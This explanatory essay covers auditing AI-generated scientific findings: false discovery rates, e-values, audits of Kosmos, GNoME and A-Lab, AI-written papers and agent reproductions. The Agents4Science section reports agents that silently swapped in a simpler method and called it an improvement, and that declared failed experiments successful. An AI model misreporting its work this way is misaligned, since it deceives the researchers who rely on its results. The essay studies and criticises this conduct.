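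An engineer first tunes the old routine by choosing better compiler settings and processing the image in larger blocks. The old routine now takes 86 milliseconds, so the apparent reduction in running time falls to 6 milliseconds out of 86, or 7 percent.

The 80 milliseconds may also be partly luck. If single timings typically vary by about 3 milliseconds, the luckiest of 1,000 equally fast candidates would look about 10 milliseconds faster than average. The engineer therefore times the old and new routines alternately, 16 times each. The old one averages 86 milliseconds and the new one 83.

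The 16 differences average 3 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 4. Dividing 4 by the square root of 16 gives a standard error of 1 millisecond. With 16 pairs, the 95 percent range extends about 2.1 standard errors either side of the average, from 0.9 to 5.1 milliseconds.

| Comparison | Old routine | New routine | Reduction in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 100 ms | 80 ms | 20% |
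| After tuning the old routine | 86 ms | 80 ms | 7% |
| After 16 pairs of new timings | 86 ms | 83 ms | 3.5% (range 1% to 6%) |

The new routine is probably faster, but by much less than the announcement claimed. If it accounts for a tenth of an application's running time, the application will finish in about 0.35 percent less time. A small laboratory would hardly notice, but a company running the routine on thousands of machines might save enough to justify the switch.

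## Checking findings from data analysis and AI-written papers

Chance can produce patterns in a dataset, so a computer can't prove that a pattern is real in the way it can prove that a method for multiplying matrices works for every input. The more patterns an AI system looks for, the more chance patterns it finds.

Suppose a system tests 1,000 hypotheses about which genes affect a disease, and 20 of them are true. Its tests have 80 percent power, meaning they detect 80 percent of real effects, so it finds 16 of the 20. The system accepts any result with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong, so 5 percent of the 980 false hypotheses also pass, adding 49 false findings. Only about a quarter of the 65 findings are real, although each would look credible in a paper of its own.

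### Corrections that need the denominator

The standard correction, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate, which is about 75 percent in this example. An analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold. For position *k* among *m* tested hypotheses, the threshold is *k*/*m* times the chosen limit. The analyst finds the last p-value below its threshold and accepts that finding and all those before it. With 1,000 hypotheses and a limit of 10 percent, the threshold is 0.001 at the tenth position and 0.0065 at the 65th.

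Now suppose the system reports only its 65 findings, and a reader who doesn't know about the other 935 tests sets *m* to 65. The threshold at the last position becomes 0.1. All 65 p-values are below 0.05, so every finding passes, including the 49 false ones.

Another safeguard is held-out data, a part of the dataset that the system cannot see while it searches. If the 65 findings are tested again on held-out data with the same power, about 13 of the 16 real ones will pass, along with two or three of the 49 false ones. This big improvement depends on the system using the held-out data only once. A system that tests all 1,000 hypotheses on the held-out data, or keeps revising until something passes, loses the benefit. The auditor therefore needs to know how many hypotheses the system tested on the held-out data.

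Analysts can also write down the hypothesis, the data cleaning steps and the test before they look at the results. Otherwise an agent can try several reasonable analyses and keep the one with the best result. With five independent attempts at a 5 percent significance threshold, a false hypothesis has a 23 percent chance of passing at least once. But an agent can write 1,000 plans as easily as one, so a plan dated before the results is weak evidence unless the register where it was filed also shows all the others.

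### How Popper tests a hypothesis

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes Popper, a system that tests a broad claim, such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", through a series of narrower predictions. One language-model agent proposes a test that could show a prediction to be wrong, and another writes the code and runs it. Formally, each test tries to refute the null hypothesis that the claimed effect does not exist.

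Popper scores the evidence with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. It can be read as the amount of money someone has after betting $1 against the null hypothesis, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If the null hypothesis is true, they cannot expect to profit.

Multiplying e-values is like staking all the winnings on the next bet. Each bet is fair whatever happened before, so the series is too, and the product still averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 can reach 20 at most one time in 20, because reaching it more often would push the average above 1. Accepting a claim only when the product is 20 or more therefore limits the chance of wrongly accepting it to 5 percent.

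If three tests give e-values of 3, 2 and 4, the running product is 3, then 6, then 24. It passes 20 at the third test, so Popper can stop and accept the claim. If the third e-value had been 0.5, the product would have dropped to 3 and Popper would have continued testing. The 5 percent limit holds even though Popper uses the results to decide when to stop, but it wouldn't hold for someone who repeated ordinary tests until a p-value fell below 0.05.

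Popper converts p-values into e-values. One valid conversion is 1/(2√*p*), which turns a p-value of 0.01 into an e-value of 5 and a p-value of 1 into 0.5. A single test would need a p-value of about 0.0006 to reach an e-value of 20, so the method is cautious.

#### Assumptions and results

The guarantee depends on three assumptions. If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every narrower test must also be true. The choice of each test must not depend on the data it will use, so the agent that designs the tests sees only the names and descriptions of the columns. The decision to stop testing must depend only on evidence already collected.

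The first assumption is the hardest to meet. Suppose Popper tests whether a gene regulates an immune signal by checking whether the two rise and fall together. They may do so simply because both are active in immune cells. Rejecting the test's null hypothesis would then be correct, but the claim that the gene regulates the signal would still be false. Another language model screens out tests that don't bear on the claim. In a sample of proposed tests, it rated 85 percent as strongly implied by the claim, while human raters gave that rating to 77 percent.

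Huang and colleagues ran Popper with a 10 percent error limit, so the product had to reach 10. On three sets of hypotheses, Popper wrongly accepted 8 to 10 percent of the false ones and found 58 to 64 percent of the true ones. Fisher's method, an older way to combine p-values, wrongly accepted 17 to 31 percent of the false ones. Without the relevance screen, Popper's error rate rose to about a third on two of the sets. Nine computational biologists doing the same kind of task had similar error rates and found a similar share of the true hypotheses, but Popper was almost ten times faster.

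These results are encouraging, but the team made its false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data. Shuffling probably removes many of the misleading correlations that real data contain, so the error rate in practice could be higher. The error rate also depends heavily on the model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, Popper accepted 78 percent of the false hypotheses in one set.

The 5 or 10 percent limit also applies to only one hypothesis at a time. Someone who runs Popper on 1,000 hypotheses with a 5 percent limit could still get 49 false findings. Huang and colleagues leave control of the false discovery rate to future work. A crude remedy is to multiply the threshold by the number of hypotheses, so that each needs a product of 20,000. That keeps the chance of even one false finding below 5 percent, but many real effects would miss the threshold.

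### The Kosmos audit

Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, takes a dataset and a research goal, then works for up to 12 hours. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that the system writes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers in an average run. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or the code behind it.

The team took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one without seeing the code or the cited papers. The scientists marked a statement as supported if they could reproduce it with their own analysis or find support in the literature. The percentages below are the published ones, and the counts were calculated from them.

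| Type of statement | Supported | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis (interpretation that combines the two) | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The low score for synthesis matters most, because a report's headline claim is usually an interpretation. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos fails to distinguish statistically significant results from scientifically valuable ones, and evaluators noticed that it tends to overstate its claims. The synthesis score is based on only 19 statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from about 36 to 77 percent. The company's own team also chose the three reports.

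Even the 85.5 percent figure measures only whether experts could reproduce the analyses, not whether the patterns are real. An expert who repeats an analysis on the same data will also reproduce any patterns that arose by chance. An average run launches 166 data analyses. If each included one test of a false hypothesis at the 5 percent threshold, about eight would pass by chance, and a careful evaluator could mark all eight as supported.

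People also chose what to report. For one of the seven discoveries in the paper, Kosmos ran for 35 cycles, but the team preferred the story in the cycle 8 report and rewrote that report's titles and summaries before producing the final version. In preliminary runs for three of the discoveries, the results varied with how people had prepared the data. The paper discloses all this, but readers could not tell it from the finished reports alone.

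#### A later audit in radiation biology

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) checked three Kosmos hypotheses independently of the company that built Kosmos. They compared each gene or group of genes that Kosmos had picked with thousands picked at random from the same data.

| Kosmos's claim | Result | Random picks that did at least as well | Auditors' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five DNA-repair genes predict how strongly cells respond to radiation | Correlation of −0.40 in 4 cell lines | 75.6% | False |
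| Activity of the gene OGT before radiation predicts how strongly radiation turns down a certain group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 in 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not significant |
| Activity of the gene CDO1 before radiation predicts how strongly radiation turns up another group of genes | Correlation of 0.70 in 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Well supported |
| Twelve genes predict the return of prostate cancer | Better than chance at ranking 248 patients | 1.7% for ranking, 37.4% for size of effect | Uncertain |

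The random comparison is useful because many gene sets predict cancer outcomes simply by reflecting how fast cells divide. But two of the verdicts are stronger than the evidence supports. Four cell lines can't refute much, because even a perfect match between two rankings of four items, in either direction, happens by chance 8 percent of the time. "Unsupported" would be fairer than "false". And if 0.39 percent of genes do as well as CDO1, a dataset with 20,000 genes contains nearly 80 such genes. A system that had searched all the genes would easily find one, so CDO1 is impressive only if Kosmos picked it for other reasons. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they used the same data as Kosmos, and new data would settle the question.

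### What acceptance of an AI-written paper shows

In March 2025 Sakana AI said that a paper by its AI Scientist system had passed peer review at a workshop of the ICLR conference. The company had picked three AI-written papers to submit, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Sakana withdrew that paper, as agreed with the organisers beforehand. Another ICLR workshop accepted short papers from Carl, a system built by the start-up Autoscience.

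These acceptances showed that AI systems could write papers that reviewers considered good enough for a workshop, but not that the results were right, because reviewers rarely rerun the code. Workshops are also less selective than main conferences, and Sakana's own staff thought that none of the three papers met the main conference's standard. They also found citation errors. One paper credited a standard type of neural network to a 2016 textbook, although its inventors had published it in 1997.

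The number of papers submitted matters here too. *AI for Auto-Research* puts the cost of an AI Scientist paper at about $15 and describes another system that wrote 100 papers in 228 hours. If a workshop wrongly accepted 5 percent of worthless papers, submitting 100 of them at $15 each would yield about five acceptances for $1,500.

#### Agents4Science

Agents4Science, an experimental conference in 2025, required an AI system as the first author of every paper. It accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe how they produced one of the accepted papers. They had language-model agents work on four research ideas. Three failed, and the fourth became the paper, which passed a code audit and review by three language models and a human expert. One AI reviewer found no significant weaknesses, but the other two and the human reviewer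 criticised the paper's narrow scope.

An auditor can learn more from the failures than from the success. In one project, the agent hit a computing limit when the training run had completed only 1 percent of its steps. The agent then replaced the planned method with a simpler one and described the change as an improvement. If a paper described the original plan, readers could detect the switch only by checking the code. Agents also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed. Even in the accepted paper, people had to tone down overoptimistic claims during editing.

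Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* covers a larger trial, in which 936 agents each led and published a study. In blind comparisons with human preprints, the agents' papers scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty. But reviews based on the text alone missed errors in the experimental code that reviewers caught when they ran the code and data. The higher score for rigour is therefore weak evidence that the experiments were sound.

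Experts who have already answered the same question can judge an AI's work in more depth. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the main questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents wrote. The agents had dropped promising ideas after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and they mostly responded to problems found in their own AI reviews by adding caveats. The test produced only two papers, and the experts knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

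### Reproducing ICML papers with agents

Agents can also check other people's papers. From 15 July to 2 August 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, invited people to use coding agents to check papers accepted by the ICML conference. Most of the evidence comes from the organisers' own account, Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, which reports that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers and 35,908 claims.

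According to an automated judge, at least one claim was confirmed in 51 percent of the papers, and 266 papers (12 percent) reproduced fully. In 23 percent, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, which is a good reason not to rely on a single reproduction attempt.

These figures don't mean that half of the papers are wrong. According to Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), participants chose their own papers, and the first 750 could claim $20 of computing each, far too little to repeat a large training run. Abid also mentions that some materials were missing and some tests were run at a reduced scale.

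The agents often fail to reproduce papers. *RECLAIM* (2026) tested agents on machine-learning papers and found that the strongest overall reproduced 41 percent when the authors had released code, data and trained models, 27 percent when it had to train the model first, and 12 percent when there was no code. By comparison, one long-running human effort reproduced 162 of 255 papers without using the authors' code, though those were different papers.

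A failed reproduction by such an agent is therefore only weak evidence that a paper is not reproducible. Suppose 90 percent of papers are reproducible, and an agent succeeds on 45 percent of those and on none of the rest. After one failure, the paper still has an 83 percent chance of being reproducible. A success is more informative, provided someone confirms that the agent ran the experiment instead of copying the number from the paper.

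### Discovery standards in physics

Particle physicists announce a discovery only when a signal reaches "five sigma", a level that chance alone would match or exceed about once in 3.5 million experiments. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, this standard would remove practically all 49 false findings. It would also remove nearly all the real ones, because tests with 80 percent power at the 5 percent threshold have only about 1 percent power at five sigma. Restoring the lost power would take more than four times as much data. Researchers can usually get that from a particle collider by running it for longer, but they can't get it from a hospital's fixed set of patient records.

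Physicists also correct for the number of places they looked. In 2015 ATLAS, an experiment at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, recorded an excess of photon pairs that might have come from a new particle. The excess was nearly four sigma at the mass where it appeared, but only about two sigma after allowing for all the masses the team had searched. It disappeared when more data arrived.

Machine learning needs extra checks because physicists often train a classifier on simulated collisions, and it can learn the simulation's faults. They fix the classifier and the selection rules before looking at the data where the signal should appear. They also test the classifier's predictions on real collisions that should contain no signal, and recalculate the result with the detector's settings shifted within their known uncertainty. The classifier only selects events, so evidence of a particle has to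 come from an excess of selected events over the number expected without the particle, not from the classifier's confidence.

The five-sigma threshold protects only against chance. In 2011 the OPERA team measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light, at about six sigma. The team later traced the result mainly to a loose fibre-optic cable. A second experiment with different equipment is the best protection against mistakes like this. When CERN announced the Higgs boson in 2012, two teams had found it independently.

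Cosmologists can't repeat the history of the universe, so they test their methods on simulated universes where they know the answer. They often hide the final result from themselves until they have settled on the analysis. A network that estimates the amount of dark matter should also work on simulations from a different program than the one used to train it. If it doesn't, it may have learned the first program's quirks. Checking results against other instruments is just as important. In 2014 the BICEP2 team announced signs of gravitational waves from the birth of the universe, but measurements from the Planck satellite helped show that dust in our galaxy could explain the signal.

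### An audit in five steps

An auditor should start with the raw data, because errors there carry through to every later step. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* gives the example of Sebastian Pios, a chemist in Hangzhou whose AI model's predictions kept differing from the boiling points in a standard database for certain molecules. He checked the original literature and found that the database was wrong. The auditor should also count the independent samples, since measuring four cell lines a thousand times each still gives only four independent samples.

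Next, the auditor checks whether the code uses the method, settings and data that the paper describes. *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) provides a useful checklist, which includes tracing every reported number to a raw result file and reading each cited source to confirm that it supports the claim. The logs should also show how many hypotheses and analyses the system tried.

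The auditor then reruns the whole analysis from the raw data on a clean machine, with several random seeds (the numbers that determine a program's random choices). If the result appears with only one seed in ten, it was due to chance.

After that, the auditor tries other reasonable analyses. *ИИ может найти нужные данные в научной статье, выполнить расчёты* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes researchers who analysed one astronomical dataset in 12 ways they had chosen in advance. Their estimates ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs (a kiloparsec is about 3,260 light years). The published value was about 2.70, and only one of the 12 analyses matched it.

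The results depended heavily on a correction of 0.02 milliarcseconds to the stars' parallax, their apparent shift as the Earth moves. Distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by parallax in milliarcseconds, so for a star with a measured parallax of 0.10, the correction reduces the distance from 10 kiloparsecs to 8.3. The paper had stated the correction, but the AI agents didn't recognise its importance until they saw its effect. An expert therefore has to decide which of the 12 analyses are defensible. If the claim holds in all of those, the choice of analysis doesn't explain it.

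New data come last because they usually take the most time and money. Before looking at them, the auditor should decide on the test, including how large an effect would count as confirmation. The auditor should also expect a smaller effect than the original, because luck tends to inflate the findings that a search selects. Kosmos, for example, claimed that ageing neurons in a vulnerable part of the mouse brain lose enzymes called flippases, which help to maintain the cell's outer membrane. Mitchener and colleagues tested this on another research group's dataset and found the same pattern, but with smaller changes. The team thinks a difference in laboratory technique probably contributed, and a third dataset made with the original technique could help to show whether luck played a part too. After the test on the other group's data, the team also had its own agent recheck the claim on the original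 data, but this added little.

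## Testing predicted materials in the laboratory

Materials scientists have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) point out in *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* that checking whether a proposed compound is stable takes at least a quantum-mechanical calculation, and checking a recipe for it takes a laboratory and often weeks of work.

A predicted crystal has to pass five stages before it becomes a useful material. Calculations have to show that it is stable, and a chemist has to make something from the right ingredients. Someone then has to prove that the product has the predicted structure, and measure the property people want, such as how well it conducts electricity. Finally, another laboratory has to repeat the result. Readers of the two best-known AI claims in this field mistook early-stage results for finished discoveries.

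### Energy above the hull

A compound is stable if its atoms cannot reach a lower energy by rearranging into other compounds or pure elements. Suppose two metals, A and B, form a known compound AB, whose energy is 100 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom below that of the separate metals. An AI system proposes A₃B. The same four atoms could instead form one unit of AB and leave two atoms of pure A, with an average energy of −50 meV per atom. If A₃B has an energy of −40 meV per atom, it is 10 meV above that mixture and will tend to split up. If it has an energy of −60 meV per atom, it is 10 meV below the mixture, so the calculation predicts that it is stable.

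The "convex hull" is the set of lines that join the most stable known compounds on a graph of energy against composition. The 10 meV is A₃B's distance from the hull.

This distance is a useful guide, but chemists have made many materials that lie above the hull. Diamond, for example, is slightly less stable than graphite, but its atoms can't easily rearrange into graphite. A material below the hull may also fail to form, because the calculation usually describes a crystal at absolute zero and compares it only with the competing materials in a database.

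The calculated energies are also uncertain. They come from density functional theory (DFT), the standard approximate method. Pires and colleagues put its typical errors at tens of meV per atom, about as large as most compounds' margin of stability. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), who tested predictions in the laboratory for *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up 31 compounds that appear in more than one database. For 14 of them, one database put the compound below the hull and another put it above.

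### Why small errors produce many false positives

Machine-learning models can estimate DFT energies in a fraction of the time a DFT calculation takes. *Matbench Discovery* (2023), the paper that introduced the main benchmark for these models, warns that even an accurate model can produce many false positives if its predictions lie close to the threshold between stable and unstable materials.

Suppose a model's predictions are always wrong by 20 meV per atom, equally often too high and too low. The model assesses 1,000 compounds that are really 10 meV above the hull and 100 that are really 10 meV below. Half of each group will appear to be below the hull, so the model will classify 550 compounds as stable, 500 of them wrongly. If the 1,000 unstable compounds were 100 meV above the hull, the same model would reject them all. The average error is the same in both cases, so a laboratory can't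 use it to work out how many of its syntheses will fail.

The benchmark therefore also scores whether models classify compounds correctly. Precision is the share of compounds predicted to be stable that are stable, and recall is the share of stable compounds that the model identifies. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. The best models scored about 0.6 when Matbench Discovery first appeared. On its leaderboard of 25 November 2026, the best score was 0.935, from DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT, which had an average error of 17 meV per atom and a precision of 93 percent.

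That is a big improvement, but judging by the published scores, about 15 percent of the test compounds are stable, and precision falls when stable compounds are rarer. If only 1 percent of 10,000 new candidates were stable, a model with the same error rates as the leading model would label about 94 stable compounds and 125 unstable ones as stable.

The benchmark also measures agreement with DFT, not with experiments. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that DFT energies define the hull for every model. A model with a perfect score could replace the DFT calculation, but researchers would still need laboratory experiments to check whether DFT was right.

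### GNoME's 2.2 million structures

In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that GNoME, a system that combines machine learning with DFT, had found 2.2 million crystal structures below the existing hull. About 380,000 remained stable once the hull included the new compounds, because they also compete with each other. DeepMind called this a tenfold expansion in the number of stable materials known to humanity.

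In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the experimental chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined samples of the predictions. They propose that a predicted material should be credible, novel and useful, and report "scant evidence" of compounds that are all three.

They first read 250 entries in a smaller collection that DeepMind had published in more detail. One entry, TbSmF₃₀, contains far more fluorine than its metals can bind, so the predicted crystal includes fluorine molecules. In many others, nearly identical metals occupy separate, fixed positions, although such metals almost always mix at furnace temperatures.

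Cheetham and Seshadri then picked ten compounds at random from the list of stable structures and matched all ten to structures already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the standard catalogue of known crystals. Most of the predictions differed from the known structures mainly in containing different elements and being less symmetrical. They also found that more than 41,000 compounds on the list, about 11 percent, contained highly radioactive elements. Some of these elements, such as actinium, exist only in tiny quantities.

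Ten compounds are too few to estimate how many of the 380,000 are novel. But the chemists also compared symmetry across the whole list, which is stronger evidence. Two types of symmetry account for about 16 percent of the structures in the ICSD but only about 2 percent of GNoME's. Artificially separating similar metals lowers a crystal's symmetry, so a difference this large suggests the problem is widespread.

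DeepMind told 404 Media, a technology news site, that it stood by all the claims in its paper, and that scientists around the world had independently made hundreds of the predicted materials. This shows that some predictions are right, which Cheetham and Seshadri did not dispute. They found the overall compositions credible and expected some of the list to be novel. But hundreds of materials are less than 0.3 percent of the 380,000 predicted, and nobody knows how many of the remaining materials chemists have tried and failed to make, so the reply doesn't show how reliable the list is.

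### A-Lab's 41 compounds

Szymanski, Rendy, Fei and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days.

A-Lab's robots mixed powders, heated them and measured how the product scattered X-rays. A crystal scatters X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing of its atoms, so the measurement produces a pattern of peaks. Software then used Rietveld refinement, which calculates the pattern a proposed structure would produce and adjusts the structure's details until that pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A-Lab counted the attempt as a success if the target material seemed to make up at least half of the powder. Otherwise it changed the recipe and tried again.

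In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) reviewed A-Lab's results and concluded that it had made no new materials. They found at least one of four errors in 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab had classed as full successes, and some products had several.

| Error | Products affected (of 36) | Example |
|---|---|---|
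| The calculated pattern fits the data very badly | 18 | Ba₂ZrSnO₆, where several peaks had no explanation |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, where the fit used a disordered structure |
| No evidence that the metals occupy separate positions | 24 | MgTi₂NiO₆, which matches a known disordered compound |
| The compound was already known | 3 | MnAgO₂, which other chemists had recently reported |

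The software checked for signs of the target but did not seriously test whether known compounds could explain the pattern as well. For the sample labelled K₂TiCr(PO₄)₃, the A-Lab fit left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could explain them with a known potassium titanium phosphate and chromium oxide, a common impurity.

The critics' own fits are not conclusive, because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs. But someone who claims a new material has to show that it fits the data better than known compounds do, so the critics didn't need to identify every powder to show that the claim lacked support.

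### How a known compound can pass for a new one

Each element in an ordered crystal has its own positions, while in a disordered crystal two or more elements share the same positions at random. DFT calculations usually need a definite atom in each position, so databases of predictions contain many ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists have known for decades.

In the predicted crystal structure of A-Lab's Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel occupy separate positions, which should produce an extra peak near 21 degrees in the X-ray diffraction pattern. The measured pattern lacks that peak.

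The spacing of the atoms in A-Lab's product suggests that it is a random mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, of a kind chemists have studied for years. The repeating unit of magnesium oxide is 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) wide, and that of nickel oxide is 4.172. When the two oxides mix, the width changes roughly in proportion to the amount of each. A-Lab's product measured 4.203, about a quarter of the way from magnesium oxide to nickel oxide. A quarter of the metal atoms in Mg₃NiO₄ are nickel, so a random mixture with the same proportion of nickel would have almost exactly this width.

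Heat favours disorder because there are many more ways to arrange atoms at random than in a fixed pattern. Free energy determines what is stable at a given temperature. Randomly mixing equal numbers of two kinds of atom lowers it by *kT* ln 2 for each atom that mixes, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV, which can easily outweigh the small energy advantage that DFT predicts for the ordered version.

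Pires and colleagues tested an AI agent that used this reasoning to reject one of its own candidates, a solar-cell material called SrSnS₂. Making the ordered compound from strontium sulphide and tin sulphide would release only 6 meV per atom. Half the compound's atoms are metals that could mix, and at 1,000 °C this disorder would lower the free energy by about 38 meV per atom. The agent concluded that a furnace would most likely produce a disordered alloy. A check like this takes minutes and can save weeks of laboratory work.

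X-ray diffraction sometimes cannot distinguish order from disorder, because X-rays scatter from electrons and neighbouring elements such as iron and cobalt have almost the same number of them. In two alloys that Di Gianluca and colleagues made, the peaks that would reveal iron–cobalt order would be at most 0.04 percent as strong as the main peak. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so neutron diffraction can distinguish some of these pairs. In other cases, the data do not cover the angle where the evidence would appear. The peak that would have confirmed A-Lab's MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ lies at 9.3 degrees, but the published data start at 10 degrees.

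Even when the software has the right data, its overall fit score can be good for a wrong structure. A missing peak may be so small that it hardly changes the score, but it can still rule out the claimed structure.

### The correction

The A-Lab team at first replied that its system could quickly show that a substance can be made, after which human chemists would take over. The team also said that the compounds were new to A-Lab, which is a much weaker claim than the original title suggested.

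In a 2026 *Author Correction* in *Nature*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they used "novel" to mean new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". The paper's title no longer contains the word. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and re-examined the patterns for the other 40 by hand. They confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 and found the remaining four inconclusive. Reviewers checked this reanalysis.

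The corrected success rate is 36 of 57, or 63 percent. Leeman and colleagues would accept only three of the original 58, or 5 percent, as correctly made, and none as new. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of success. According to Di Gianluca and colleagues, the correction accepts partly disordered versions of a target, whereas the critics require evidence of the predicted order. The 63 percent figure helps show whether robots can follow and adjust recipes, but not how often A-Lab discovers a material.

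### A stricter test of 34 predictions

In November 2026, Di Gianluca and colleagues reported a test with the stricter definition. They tried to make 34 compounds from three large databases by melting each compound's ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and inexpensive. They counted a result as a new material only if the predicted ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before.

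Three of the 34 passed: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. Another five formed either a predicted structure or a different ordered structure of the same composition, but earlier papers had already reported three of these. Ten formed disordered versions of the prediction, and 11 separated into several compounds. The other five gave a different disordered mixture or a pattern that the team couldn't identify.

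The team missed some earlier reports when it chose its targets because the databases' labels were incomplete. One compound was in the ICSD, but another database still marked it as "theoretical".

Three simple filters would have narrowed the 34 targets to 11. These 11 were below the hull in one database, had less than a 20 percent predicted probability of disorder, and kept their shape in a simulation of atomic vibrations. Eight of them formed an ordered crystal of the right composition, and none of the other 23 targets did. None of the filters needs a new DFT calculation. But the team identified the filters from the same 34 results, so they will probably work less well on new targets.

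The success rate also varies greatly between families of compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier project on a well-understood family, where 15 of 16 predicted compounds formed, all at compositions nobody had reported. In another project, on sulphides and selenides, none of the 15 predicted compounds formed. A laboratory should therefore base its estimates on results from similar compounds. It can get some of these results by testing a dozen predictions before committing to hundreds.

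### How automated laboratories identify their products now

Newer software is designed to avoid A-Lab's main mistake by comparing several explanations for each diffraction pattern. *Dara* (2025) describes a program that does this automatically for powder X-ray data. The comparison helps only if the explanations include known disordered compounds.

Di Gianluca and colleagues considered disordered structures when identifying the compounds in their samples. Their laboratory was not robotic, but robotic laboratories could use their analysis as a model. For each sample, a program searched known structures and every relevant database prediction, and the team added a fully disordered version of each ordered structure. The program ranked combinations of structures by how well they matched the measured pattern, how stable they were and whether they agreed with the amounts of each ingredient. The researchers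 also identified the compounds by hand and made the final decisions. Even so, they could not distinguish order from disorder in three samples.

Some robotic laboratories mostly avoid the problem by working on a familiar type of material and optimising a property they can measure. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), a review, describes a system called Rainbow that carried out 3,648 syntheses of light-emitting nanocrystals, adjusting the recipes to improve their efficiency and colour purity. A brighter crystal is an improvement whether or not its structure is new. But a laboratory that claims to have made a new compound still needs evidence of the compound's structure, and software alone can't yet provide that evidence reliably.

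### From a confirmed compound to a useful material

A compound that forms as predicted may still lack the property that made it interesting. The few materials predicted by GNoME for which uses were suggested were mostly proposed as solid conductors of lithium ions for batteries. Cheetham and Seshadri objected that many of these materials contain elements such as tellurium or iodine, which let lithium move easily but tend to break down at a battery's voltage.

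Calculated properties also need to be measured. After rejecting SrSnS₂, the agent in Pires and colleagues' test proposed another solar material, Sr₂ZnP₂. A model predicted that its band gap, which determines the light it can absorb, was 1.63 electronvolts, and a fuller calculation gave 1.50. That agreement supports the model, but the agent found no measurement of the gap and no solar cell made from the compound.

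Results need repeating because an impurity in a sample can produce the property claimed for the material. In 2023 a South Korean team claimed that a compound called LK-99 was a superconductor at room temperature. Other laboratories traced a sudden drop in its electrical resistance to copper sulphide in the samples, and found that pure crystals were insulators. Anyone repeating a result should therefore test both the original sample and a fresh one made from the published recipe.

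| Stage | What to ask for | What can pass for success |
|---|---|---|
| Computed stability | Distance from the hull in several databases, and the predicted probability of disorder | A missing competitor, or a margin smaller than the calculation's error |
| Synthesis | The full recipe, the number of attempts and the share of the product that is the target | A powder that is mostly known compounds or leftover ingredients |
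| Identity | Raw X-ray data, fits of ordered, disordered and known alternatives, and a chemical analysis | A known disordered compound |
| Property | A measurement on a nearly pure sample | A calculated value, or the effect of an impurity |
| Repetition | A fresh sample from another laboratory with the same structure and property | A second measurement of the original sample |

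## Testing biological and medical hypotheses

Unlike a predicted material, which only has to work in a sample, a predicted treatment has to work in people. Cells and animals are imperfect substitutes for patients, so biologists build evidence in stages. Each new stage rules out some explanation that the earlier ones left open.

### The sequence of evidence

Suppose an AI system searches data on gene activity and proposes that an existing drug slows scarring in the kidney. In the first experiment, or assay, a biologist adds the drug to human kidney cells and measures how much scar protein they make. Some cells should get only the liquid that carries the drug, to show how much scar protein cells make without the drug. Others should get a compound known to reduce scarring, to show that the assay can detect an effect. The biologist should also count the living cells, because a drug that kills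 cells would also reduce the amount of scar protein.

The second assay should work on a different principle from the first. If the first detects the protein by the light from a dye, a drug that absorbs that light will seem to work. Suppose 10 of 1,000 drugs really work, and the first assay detects 90 percent of those but wrongly passes 5 percent of the rest. About 59 drugs will pass, of which 9 really work. A second assay with the same error rates but unrelated causes of error would leave about 8 real hits and 2 or 3 false ones. If the second assay used the same dye, most of the 50 false hits could pass again.

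The next step is to test the proposed mechanism. If the drug is supposed to work by blocking a certain enzyme, it should have no effect on cells that lack the gene for that enzyme. If it still reduces scarring in those cells, the explanation is wrong, though the drug may be useful anyway.

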